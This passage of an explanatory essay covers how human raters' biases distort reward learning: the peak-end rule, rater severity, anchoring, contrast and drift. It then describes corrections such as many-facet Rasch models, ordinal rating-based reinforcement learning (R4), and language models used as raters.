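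Two experiments favour averaging. In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* (Lim, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 66 men rated photographs of women for attractiveness and later rated short sequences of those photographs. The average of a whole sequence predicted its rating better than the peak and end did, although the peak and end still mattered. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation* (Mason, Brown and colleagues, 2024), people saw seven numbers at a time and said what they would pay for another draw from the same sequence. The average of all seven predicted their bids better than either the average of the numbers they could recall or a rule that gave extra weight to recent numbers. But Mason and colleagues had set the value of a sequence equal to its average and rewarded accurate bids, so people had good reason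 to average. Every sequence also had seven numbers, so the average was always the sum divided by seven, and the experiment cannot separate averaging from adding.

Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that the peak-end rule was universal. They expected duration to matter when an episode was much longer or shorter than people anticipated, and suspected that the opening moments sometimes dominate. The evidence that people underweight duration is therefore stronger than the evidence that they attend only to the peak and the end. This distinction matters less for reward learning, because a rater who averages the moments of an episode can mislead the program in the same direction as one who follows the peak-end rule.

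### What regression learns from such a rater

Suppose that each step in state A is worth 2 points to a person and each step in state B is worth 1. She likes both, so an extra step in B should always improve a run. But her ratings follow the peak-end rule, and she rates two runs:

- Four steps in A have a peak of 2 and an end of 2, so she rates the run 2.
- The same four steps followed by one in B have a peak of 2 and an end of 1, so she rates the run 1.5.

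The regression looks for a reward a for each step in A and a reward b for each step in B whose sums match her ratings:

4a = 2

4a + b = 1.5

The solution is a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Both equations hold exactly, so the fitting error is again zero and doesn't reveal the problem. The smaller scale of the numbers is harmless, but the negative value of b makes an agent avoid steps in B. If it can stop after four steps in A, it will, even though a step in B would have given the person another point.

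Letting the regression add a constant to every run's score would not help, because the difference between the two ratings alone fixes b at −0.5. More varied data would help a little. If she also rates a run with four steps in A and ten in B, she gives it 1.5 again, because its peak and end are the same. The best fit to all three runs then puts A at 0.44 and B at −0.03, which nearly removes the penalty on B, but the agent still avoids it.

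Suppose instead that she averages all the steps. She rates the first run 2 and the second 1.8, the mean of four 2s and a 1. The regression again gives A a reward of 0.5, but it gives B a reward of −0.2. B lowers the average because it is less good than the other steps, and a regression that treats her ratings as sums can fit the lower rating only by giving B a negative reward, as if she disliked it.

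### Recalling how well a robot did

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, looked for similar effects in ratings of a robot. They analysed data from 53 people who watched six videos of a robot arm fetching parts for a flat-pack table. The arm brought all the required parts in two videos, only some of them in two, and none in the other two. Everyone saw the same videos, but in one of three orders: failures first and successes last, failures in the middle, or successes first and failures last.

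After each video, the participants rated how competently the robot had performed in it, from 1 to 7. After all six videos, they played a short memory game to separate the videos from the final rating, and then rated the robot's overall competence.

| Order of the videos | Average of the six ratings | Rating recalled at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rising competence | 3.46 | 3.44 |
| Failures in the middle | 3.73 | 3.56 |
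| Falling competence | 3.61 | 2.18 |

The order hardly affected the average of the six ratings, but it did affect the final rating. People who had seen the failures last remembered the robot as much less competent than they had rated it along the way. They also trusted it less, at 2.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.68 and 3.65 for the other two orders.

The peak-end rule predicts roughly this pattern if the peak is the worst moment. Suppose a failure scores 1, a partial success 4 and a success 7. The mean of the worst and last videos is then 4 in the first two orders, the same as the mean of all six videos, but 1 in the falling order. If the peak were the best moment, the rule would predict inflated ratings for the first two orders, but Luebbers and colleagues found none. The results are clearer evidence that a bad ending matters than that people combine it with a peak.

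A rater might also have had a reason to mark down a robot that finished badly. If its performance seems to be getting worse, it is likely to do worse next time, and trust should probably depend on that. But the competence question was about how well the robot had done its tasks. It had done the same six tasks equally well in every order, so a score meant to measure its total performance should not have changed.

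### Short clips, replays and running ratings

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people rated short video segments, instead of whole episodes, as "good" or "bad", for example. Raters have less to forget in a short clip. If all the clips are the same length, the average is also just the sum divided by a fixed number, so a rater who averages the moments instead of adding them up still teaches the program the right rewards, but in different units.

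A peak-end rater is harder to correct, but short clips help with her too. Suppose she rates every two-step clip made from A and B. She gives AA and BA a 2, AB a 1.5 and BB a 1. The regression learns rewards of about 1.06 for A and 0.56 for B. The signs are right, and the ratio of 1.9 is close to the true ratio of 2. With all 16 four-step clips, the rewards are 0.52 and 0.34, a ratio of about 1.6, so the distortion grows with the length of the clip.

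Even with short clips, people may not add up the moments. The films in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study lasted from about half a minute to two minutes, and the students still neglected duration. Cutting a run into clips also creates endings that the run did not have. A rater who knows that a clip is a fragment might give its last frame less weight. In an earlier study by Fredrickson, people's judgement of a new acquaintance closely matched their feelings during the last conversation if they thought the relationship was over, but not if they expected to talk again. That study did not involve watching clips of somebody else, however.

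A second remedy is to let people rewatch the behaviour. Bewley and Lecue asked people to compare pairs of trajectories, shown side by side as looping videos with no time limit, and hoped that unlimited viewing would partly reduce the peak-end effect. It should help if the cause is forgetting. However, the subjects who read lists of discomfort ratings could see every number and still didn't add them up, so rewatching may not be enough.

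Ratings during the episode look more promising. Luebbers and colleagues recommend collecting them at intervals and averaging them, because their between-video ratings were very stable, but they warn that frequent questions can bore or tire people. A reward-learning program should add the ratings, and can average them only when the runs have the same length. Rating during the episode also makes it easier to assign credit, because each rating covers fewer steps. Combining the ratings assumes that raters mean the same thing by a 3 early and late in a session.

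The program would have to use these ratings instead of the final verdict, because collecting both would not correct the verdict. The students in the cold-water experiment reported their discomfort continuously, and 69% still chose the long trial. When Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the running reports, 65% chose it (24 of 37 participants). Interrupting an episode to collect ratings may also change the verdict in ways that are hard to predict, since the two experiments in *On the making of an experience* showed that people combine moments differently when an episode seems to have several parts rather than one.

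### Endings that people value

All these remedies treat the peak-end rule as a mistake, but people may care about how things end. Ariely and Loewenstein list studies in which people preferred sequences that improve over time, including payments, holidays and spells of waiting in a queue. Someone who wants the best day of her holiday to come last is not making an error. If she rates a robot's runs by the same standard, her ratings are right and the reward model is wrong, because a sum over states gives a good moment the same value wherever it comes.

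The program could then change its model so that the state also records the best reward so far. A reward function can then give nothing until the final step, when it gives the mean of the peak and the end. This reproduces the ratings of 2 and 1.5 exactly. The agent would still stop before B, but in this case stopping would be what the person wants. The two ratings alone are not enough to tell whether the agent is doing what she wants or depriving her of something she likes.

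Kahneman and colleagues argue that the students in their experiment made a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage of the long trial that would justify the extra pain. The experimenters also did not believe that a student who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would turn down a dry towel to keep his hand in while the water warmed slightly. This is plausible, but they did not test it by offering anyone a towel. They also admit that it is not obvious which preference should count when a person who has tried both versions of a painful procedure prefers the longer one.

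A strict peak-end preference is hard to defend on reflection, since it makes one step in A exactly as good as four hundred. Some extra concern for endings is much easier to defend, particularly when the ending is the point of the task, as when a robot has to leave a parcel at a door. To put the towel question to a rater, an experimenter could pause the video after the fourth step in A and ask whether one step in B would be better than stopping. If she says yes and later rates the longer run lower, her ratings conflict with her own judgement of the step, which is a reason to distrust them. If she says no, the program should change its reward model.

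## Whether raters use a scale consistently

A rater who has judged a robot's run correctly still has to turn her judgement into a number. Someone who agrees with her completely might pick a different number, and so might she on another day. A program that treats every rating of 3 as equivalent will attribute these differences to the robot's behaviour.

Individual raters are often inconsistent. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, cite a study of recommendation systems by Jasberg and Sizov in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again, even after a short interval. Ratings near the ends of a scale tend to be more consistent than those in the middle. Some of this inconsistency is noise, but raters also distort scores systematically.

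### Severe, lenient and cautious raters

Researchers in educational testing have studied these distortions for decades, because examinations depend on many people marking essays to the same standard. A *severe* rater scores the same work lower than other raters would, and a *lenient* one scores it higher. A rater with a *central tendency* avoids both ends of the scale.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) looked for these habits in ratings that OpenAI had released with its research on training summarisation models from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, one of whom also kept to the middle of the scale. When two people rated the same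 summary for accuracy, their scores were more than one point apart 23% of the time.

These ratings were used to compare finished models, not to train them. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish expect rater effects to matter more in AI work than in exams. Testing companies employ large pools of experienced markers, while AI developers often hire smaller, temporary groups, in which a few unusual raters can shift the results.

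Language models that score text in place of people can differ even more in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models score student essays. On Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On English essays the gap was 15–33% of the scale, whereas two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Yet the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant gap between two raters, so a developer who checks only correlation won't notice that one is much harsher.

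Most of OpenAI's 15 raters of summaries leaned towards the top score of 7, so central tendency was not the main problem with their ratings. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that in another set of news summaries, people gave 5 out of 5 to 89% of summaries for factual consistency and to 88% for fluency. The summaries may have been that good, or the raters may have failed to distinguish between them. Either way, a program learns little from ratings that are nearly all the same.

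In the same comparison, language models more clearly avoided the extremes of the scale. People gave the top score for coherence to 25% of the summaries, but the model Gemini-Pro gave it to fewer than 1%. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier studies with similar findings. Examples in the prompt can change how often a model gives the top score. Gemini-Flash gave the top score for fluency to 1% of summaries, and to 68% when its prompt included four examples.

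### The halo effect

A rater's overall impression can also affect how she rates separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this *halo effect* in job appraisals in 1920. Elangovan and colleagues argue that it affects ratings of language models, because people tend to believe text that is easy to read. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used rating scales of this kind to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete. Someone rating a delivery robot might assume that it handled the parcel carefully because it moves smoothly.

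The four scores in OpenAI's data rose and fell together, with an average internal consistency of 0.85, where 1 would mean they were perfectly correlated. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would summaries that really are good or bad in several ways at once. One of the four scores was also for overall quality, which is supposed to reflect the other three.

Asking about each quality separately may reduce the halo effect. When Sunkavalli's models scored each aspect of an essay in a separate request, the effect fell by half. It is unclear whether the models showed a stronger halo effect than trained human markers, because two methods of comparison gave different results.

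Putting questions on separate screens can also change people's answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes earlier research in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They found hate speech in 41.3% of the tweets when both questions were on one screen, and splitting the questions over two screens changed the results significantly. We can't tell from this difference alone which layout gives better labels.

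### Anchors

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, tested for it in 77 crowdworkers who rated chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Each worker saw 50 sets of replies to Reddit conversations and could enter any number as a rating.

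The experimenters assigned the workers at random to four groups. Two groups also saw a standard reply from the original conversation, with a stated value of 100 for both qualities, and the other two did not. Within each pair, one group answered both questions on one screen and the other answered them on separate screens.

| Layout | Mean rating without the standard | Mean rating with the standard | Increase |
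|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 58.92 | 72.94 | 24% |
| One question per screen | 61.25 | 69.02 | 13% |

The standard raised the ratings in both layouts. Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the number 100 or the text of the reply caused the increase. It is also unclear which ratings were wrong, because the workers without a standard had to decide for themselves what a rating of 60 meant. The standard may have made the scale clearer as well as pulling ratings towards 100.

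The standard also made workers agree more in three of the four comparisons. With both questions on one screen, agreement on readability rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. With separate screens, agreement on coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, although agreement on readability fell slightly. Santhanam and colleagues suggest that anchoring may explain the greater consistency. If so, raters who start from the same example may agree because they share an anchor, so their agreement is poor evidence that their ratings are accurate.

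### Contrast with the run just seen

A mediocre run may look good after a terrible one and poor after an excellent one. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested for this *contrast effect* in ratings of agents that had learned to play Atari games. They recruited 900 crowdworkers for six experiments. In the main three, on Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout, each worker watched two recordings and rated each from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second recording always showed a moderately skilled agent. The first showed a beginner, an expert or another moderately skilled agent, depending on the worker's group. Workers could not see the game score.

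About a third of the workers failed questions that checked their understanding, which left 31 to 41 in each group. In all three games, people rated the moderate agent higher if they had just seen a beginner and lower if they had just seen an expert. Ramesh and colleagues compared these ratings with the control group's ratings of its first recording. Their test statistics imply that a randomly chosen rating given after a beginner would be higher than a randomly chosen control rating 66–69% of the time, and one given after an expert would be lower 63–66% of the time, counting each tie as half. With no effect, each figure would be 50%.

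The control ratings came from first recordings and the others from second recordings, so position might explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the beginner and the expert moved the ratings in opposite directions.

In a further experiment with Pong, workers could see the game score. A rating given after watching a beginner was higher than a control rating 73% of the time, so an objective measure on the screen did not prevent the contrast effect. The effect of watching an expert was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

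Ramesh and colleagues also report that contrast effects can reduce an agent's performance by up to 98%, but this figure comes from simulated trainers. The simulation multiplied the game's own rewards by a factor that shrank as the agent's best score rose. In Breakout, agents trained on the unaltered rewards averaged 24.2 points. When the factor shrank exponentially with every new high score, they averaged 0.3. When it shrank linearly and changed only halfway through training, they averaged 40.9, more than with the unaltered rewards. The damage therefore depends on how a trainer's standards change over a long session, but the experiments with people measured only the effect of a single earlier recording.

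Shuffling the order of the runs helps, because then no type of run always follows an especially good or bad one. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), people rated several machine translations side by side, with the positions shuffled. Individual ratings showed some evidence of bias, but its effect on the overall evaluation of quality was negligible.

### Drift

A rater's standards can also change gradually, for example through fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average number of times they gave the same label in a row rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, with a clear upward trend for two of the three. Agreement between them fell most steeply in the same late batches, which suggests they were labelling with less thought.

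Drift is easier to see when there are right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each sorted 200 pictures into ten categories. Their average accuracy was 94.9%, but one of them improved at the start, stayed near perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. The researchers chose this person to illustrate drift, so the case doesn't show how common drift is.

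When there are no right answers, an experimenter can check a rater's consistency by secretly repeating some items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether a certain style of sentence in research papers was annoying. They gave the same label to 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. One of them called 5.6% of sentences from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch, so fatigue during a session is an unlikely explanation.

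The items in that study appeared in random order, so drift affected all types of sentence about equally. An experimenter who collects ratings while a robot learns can't shuffle the runs, because the later ones don't exist yet. If ratings rise over a month, the robot may have improved or the rater may have become more lenient. Adding some of the first week's recordings to later sessions would help distinguish the two.

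### Estimating quality and severity together

The standard correction for severity is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which psychologists developed for tests and examinations. It estimates the quality of each run and the severity of each rater at the same time. In the form that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use, the model is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

where P(k) is the probability that a rater puts a run in category k, and

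- θ is the quality of the run
- δ is the difficulty of the question, since it may be harder to score well for safety than for speed
- ρ is the severity of the rater
- τₖ is the threshold for moving up from category k − 1 to category k

Adding one unit of severity has the same effect as removing one unit of quality. A program searches for the values that make the ratings most probable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater her own thresholds to allow for central tendency. On a three-category scale, a rater with thresholds of −1 and 1 puts an average run in the middle category 58% of the time, while a rater with thresholds of −3 and 3 does so 91% of the time.

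The thresholds can also show that a scale isn't working. They should rise from one category to the next, since "strongly agree" ought to require more than "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol fitted the model to nine language models' ratings of social media comments and found thresholds out of order on questions about violence and genocide. The language models' ratings for violence agreed fairly well, so their agreement was not evidence that the scale worked.

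The correction leaves a lot of noise in individual ratings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. The model separated good summaries from bad ones with a reliability of 0.86 out of 1, but its predictions of individual ratings were typically off by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale.

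### Why raters need to see some of the same runs

Suppose Ann and Ben rate recordings of the delivery robot as bad, neutral or good. There is only one question, so δ is zero, and the thresholds are −1 and 1. On the model's scale, the dry path has a quality of 1, the mixed path 0 and the muddy path −1. Ann is severe, with ρ = 1, and Ben is lenient, with ρ = −1. At first, Ann rates only the dry path and Ben only the muddy one. Later, they both rate the mixed path.

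| Rater and path | θ − ρ | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, dry path | 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Ben, muddy path | 0 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Ann, mixed path | −1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ben, mixed path | 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% |

Ann's and Ben's ratings look identical until they rate the mixed path. From those ratings, the program might infer that the two paths are equally good and the two raters equally severe, or even that the muddy path is better and Ben is more severe. More ratings of this kind would not settle the matter, however many there were, because adding the same number to Ann's severity and to the dry path's quality leaves every probability unchanged.

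Ann and Ben saw the same recordings of the mixed path, so the gap of 2 between Ann's −1 and Ben's 1 must come from a difference in severity. Ann's value of θ − ρ on the dry path equals Ben's on the muddy path, so the dry path must be better by 2. This assumes that each rater is equally severe on every path.

With more raters, not every pair has to share runs. If Ann shares runs with Ben, and Ben with Carol, the program can compare Ann with Carol through Ben. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings for each item, but warn that this is not enough if one group of raters scores only items that no other group sees.

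Assigning runs at random can partly substitute for overlap. Ann's and Ben's runs should then have about the same average quality, so a persistent gap between their average ratings suggests that one of them is more severe. A reward function can also link raters who share no runs. If the same weights for mud and dry ground apply to everyone, the program can learn them from differences within each rater's scores, as long as each rater sees enough variety. This approach depends on the assumption that quality is a sum over steps.

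Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that correcting for the raters changed the ranking of summarisation models. T5 had the highest raw average among the models, but after the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and summaries written by people. This corrected ranking needs caution, because they could not fit one statistical model to all the data and instead fitted a separate one for each summarisation system. With nothing linking the fits, their zero points can differ. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

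The usual model also assumes that a rater's severity stays constant, whatever order she sees the items in. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets severity change over a sequence. Repeated items provide evidence about such changes. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), 16 people were asked to rate 800 translations, 200 of which were deliberately placed in two different sections of the task.

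### Biases that every rater shares

A Rasch model can correct Ann only by comparing her with other people. Suppose she and Ben both find recordings of the long, dry path tedious, and each takes 3 off its quality on the model's scale. They now rate every path, so their assignments overlap completely. The gap in severity between them is still 2, and the model fits perfectly. But it estimates the dry path's quality as −2, below the muddy path's −1, so a robot trained on these estimates would go through the mud.

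If only Ann found the dry path tedious, the program could add a term for how each rater treats each kind of run. We could then see that she and Ben disagree about the dry path in particular, but not who was right. Even with a hundred raters, the program would still have to take the majority's view as the standard.

Severity that all raters share is also undetectable, because the model depends only on the difference between quality and severity. This severity doesn't change the order of the runs, but it matters if the developer needs to know whether the best run is good enough.

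Removing a shared bias takes evidence from outside the group. Sunkavalli calibrated language models against essays that people had already scored. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly failed dropped from 56% to 10%, although the model's particular disagreements with people remained. Averaging repeated scores from the same model made them more stable, but not as accurate as a second human marker's. An examination board can treat trained markers' scores as a standard, but a separate standard is harder to find when the aim is to learn what the raters themselves want.

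Even if raters share no bias, the corrected numbers are not necessarily rewards. A gap of 2 between two runs on the model's scale means that raters are much more likely to put one in a higher category than the other. The difference in value to the raters need not be twice that of a gap of 1. The program may therefore rank the runs correctly but get the distances between them wrong.

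## The view that only the order of ratings should be trusted

If one rater's 3 means the same as another's 4, and neither rater keeps to the same standard all month, a program could use only the order of their ratings. A "good" run is then better than a "neutral" one by an unknown amount. The program can either treat the ratings as ordered categories or ask raters only which of two runs is better.

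Both methods drop only the assumption that the steps on the rating scale are equal. They still assume that each run has a return and that the rater responds to it, so they don't help with raters who fail to add up the reward from each moment.

### Ratings as ordered categories

Devin White and colleagues, in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, modelled how a person sorts short video clips into categories such as bad, neutral and good. The program begins with an arbitrary reward function and improves it by repeating four steps:

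1. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip to get a predicted return.
2. It rescales the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
3. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per category and calculates how likely the person was to choose each category.
4. It adjusts the reward function to make the categories she really chose more probable.

The formula for the third step is

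P(category i) = exp(−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / sum of the same expression over all categories

where x is the clip's rescaled return, Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of the category, and k reflects how reliably the person sorts. If x lies inside an interval, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. For the other categories the exponent is negative, so the interval that contains x always gets the highest probability.

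Suppose there are three categories, with boundaries at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and k is 30. For a clip with a return of 0.5, the product of the brackets for the middle category is −1/36, so the exponent is 30/36, or 0.83, and its exponential is 2.30. For each of the outer categories, the product is 1/12, the exponent is −2.5 and the exponential is 0.082. The middle category therefore has a probability of 2.30 / (2.30 + 0.082 + 0.082), or 0.93.

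| Rescaled return | Bad | Neutral | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (on the boundary) | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
| 0.40 | 21% | 79% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 93% | 3% |

These probabilities depend heavily on k, which in practice is a setting to tune. With k = 1, the middle category's share in the last row falls to 36%, and the other two get 32% each. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) tried five values of k in six tests, and k = 1 gave the highest average performance in four of them. The paper is described as a work in progress, and some of the differences were smaller than the margins of error. Its raters were simulated and made no mistakes, so unreliable ratings can't explain why a low k did well.

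### How the boundaries follow the rater

White and colleagues set the boundaries so that each interval contains as many clips as the person put in that category, which means the boundaries don't have to be equally spaced. The program sorts the clips by predicted return, counts off as many as the person rated bad, starting from the lowest, and puts the first boundary halfway between the last clip counted and the next one. It does the same for the other categories.

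Suppose Ann and Ben rate the same ten clips, and the predicted returns are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.55, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Ann, who is severe, calls seven clips bad, two neutral and one good, so her boundaries are 0.575 and 0.9. Ben calls two bad, three neutral and five good, so his are 0.125 and 0.35. The program sets the boundaries so that each interval contains as many clips as the rater put in that category, even if some clips fall outside the interval for their own category. It recalculates the boundaries as the reward function changes.

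Ann's severity therefore shifts her boundaries and need not distort the rewards. This is simpler than estimating her severity with a Rasch model, but it works only if the program learns from one rater at a time or the raters share a standard. If the program pools Ann's and Ben's ratings, it has to use one set of boundaries for both, and a clip that Ann calls bad and Ben calls neutral will again look like a disagreement about the robot.

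A rater's standard can affect learning even when she is the only rater. When Rose and colleagues made their simulated rater stricter or more lenient in a task where an agent learns to run, the agent's performance changed. One likely reason is that an extreme standard puts nearly every clip in the same category, which leaves the program little to learn from.

### Ranking one run from each category

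Kharyal and colleagues object that the category model assumes too much about runs with the same label. Training pulls the predicted returns of all the runs in a category towards one value, which for a middle category is the midpoint of its interval. But two runs that a person rates as neutral may differ in value, and the shared rating is not evidence that they are equal.

Their alternative, *ranked return regression* or R4, has no boundaries. At each training step, the program

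1. draws one run from each category
2. calculates the predicted return of each run
3. ranks the runs by these returns, starting from 0
4. adjusts the reward function to reduce the average squared difference between the ranks and the person's ratings

Suppose the delivery robot's owner rates the muddy path 0, the mixed path 1 and the dry path 2, and the program's first reward function predicts returns of 4, 3 and 5. The ranks are then 1, 0 and 2, and the error is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Training lowers the predicted return of the muddy path and raises that of the mixed path until their ranks swap and the error is 0. Returns of 2, 3 and 5 and returns of 2, 3 and 300 both give an error of 0, so training does not favour either set.

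Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so a small adjustment to the reward function usually leaves them unchanged, and the program has no way to determine which adjustments are improvements. R4 therefore uses *soft ranks*, which change gradually with the returns. In an example from Kharyal and colleagues, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2 and soft ranks of 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. With less smoothing, soft ranks come closer to ordinary ones.

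Because R4 uses only the order, the categories can also change during training. Early on, when the agent does almost everything badly, a rater can sort runs into several degrees of bad. Once better runs appear, the program can merge those degrees into a single low category.

### What R4 guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a reward function has the lowest ranking error exactly when it gives every run in a higher category a higher return than every run in a lower one. The set of these reward functions is *complete*, meaning that it includes every reward function that fits the categories, and *minimal*, meaning that it includes no others. It therefore includes the rater's own reward function. White and colleagues' method lacks this guarantee, since the rater's own reward function may not be among its best fits.

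The proof assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function, that the program can represent it, and that she sorts runs by their return without error. It also requires accurate ranks, but with three categories it still holds if the soft ranks are off by less than 0.45. The soft ranks in the example above are too smooth to meet this limit, though Kharyal and colleagues show that a lower setting usually gives exact ranks.

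A minimal set can still be large. Suppose the program is given the 10 points for the delivery and the 1-point penalty for each dry square, and has to learn the penalty m for each muddy square. The returns are 10 − 2m for the muddy path, 7 − m for the mixed path and 5 for the dry path. These are in the right order whenever m is more than 3, so 4 and 300 fit equally well. Accurate scores would have shown that m was 4, but the order gives only a lower limit, as the owner's own choice of path did. Categories for more varied runs would narrow the range.

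Kharyal and colleagues also consider ratings that contain errors. The expected squared error is smallest when a run's rank equals its average rating, so random errors do little harm if better runs still get higher ratings on average. The analysis ignores the fact that errors also affect which runs the program draws together. A consistent bias, such as the owner's dislike of long recordings, can still do harm.

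### Tests with simulated and human ratings

Kharyal and colleagues first calculated ratings from the built-in reward functions of simulated robot tasks. In all three tasks with a fixed set of ratings, agents trained with R4 either learned faster or performed better at the end than agents trained with White and colleagues' method. In six tasks where the program collected ratings during training, the researchers also tested three algorithms that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all the other methods in three of these tasks and reached higher final returns in four. The comparison-based algorithms received as many comparisons as R4 did ratings, although a person would have had to watch twice as many clips to make them.

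They then recruited eight people. Seven rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged robot learning to hop. The participants could replay clips, skip any they were unsure about and choose their own number of categories. They used between 4 and 12 categories, and some put only one clip in a category. The program learned from 100 of each person's ratings in each task.

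| Task | Final return with R4 | Final return with the earlier method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopping | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned faster in both tasks. In a workload survey, participants gave an average rating of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is low. Kharyal and colleagues added the survey partway through the study, so the first three participants didn't complete it.

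These are good results for so few ratings, but the participants were not typical of the public. Seven of the eight worked in computing, including three in reinforcement learning. They also received instructions about what to value. For the reaching task, the instructions ranked staying near the target above reaching it several times, which in turn ranked above reaching it once and leaving. The study therefore shows that R4 can learn a described task from people's uneven scales. It provides less evidence that R4 can learn what people want when nobody has told them what counts as good.

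The comparison with the earlier method may also depend on the large number of categories. In the simulated tests, the earlier method performed worse as the number of categories moved away from its best range, while R4 remained stable. The study with people did not include a method that learns from comparisons.

### Other ways to use the categories

Several variants of the category formula appeared in 2025. In one, Rose and colleagues replaced the product with the squared distance between a clip's return and the midpoint of the category's interval. When all the intervals have the same width, this gives the same probabilities as before. When the widths differ, it can favour a category whose interval doesn't contain the return. For example, if one category runs from 0 to 0.8 and another from 0.8 to 1, a clip at 0.7 is closer to the upper midpoint, so the formula makes the upper category more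 likely. In Rose and colleagues' tests, neither formula was consistently better, but the new one was less sensitive to the simulated rater's standard.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) criticises the original method's training objective, *cross-entropy*, for ignoring the order of the categories. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the category the person chose. It generally treats all wrong categories alike, but the original method's probabilities already take account of order. For a clip with a return of 0.4 in the table above, the penalty is 1.6 if the person called it bad and 5.6 if she called it good.

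Wu and colleagues combine this objective with a second one that converts each rating into a target return and penalises the squared distance from it. The program learns how much weight to give each objective. In six simulated tasks, the combination consistently outperformed the original method. However, the researchers chose a logarithm for the conversion, which fixes the distance between neighbouring categories. Their method therefore brings back the assumption about spacing that ordered categories were meant to avoid. The simulated ratings followed fixed thresholds, so the tests do not show whether this assumption matters with people whose scales are uneven.

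*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the ratings both to learn a reward function and to adjust the agent's policy directly. The program compares the policy with the rated clips and pushes it further from those with low ratings than from those with high ones.

### Language models as raters

Categories are also convenient for collecting ratings from machines. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that has since been superseded. Given a description of the task and pictures of what the robot was doing, the model wrote an analysis of the pictures and then chose a category such as bad, average or good.

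In the tests with a simulated robot arm, each rating covered a single image. In the simulated household tasks, the model received several steps at once but rated each separately. The rater did not have to combine the moments of an episode into one overall rating in either case.

Early in training almost every rating is "bad", so a small random sample may contain nothing else, and the program then can't place the boundaries between the categories. Luu and colleagues changed White and colleagues' method so that every sample included all the categories and the rare ones got more weight.

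The second change reduces the effect of careless labels. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one absurd label can dominate training. For a clip on the boundary between bad and neutral in the table above, the penalty is 7.4 if the model labels it good, over ten times the 0.69 for a label of bad. Luu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. The penalties then become 2.0 for good and 1.0 for bad, and no penalty can exceed 2. This change improved performance more than balancing the categories did.

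The method outperformed the other ways of getting rewards from vision-language models in six of seven groups of tasks. One competing method used Gemini to compare two runs instead of rating one. It did about as well at opening a drawer, but learned almost nothing in the household tasks, where it had only about 75 comparisons per task. Luu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models reported a difference between two equally good or equally bad runs.

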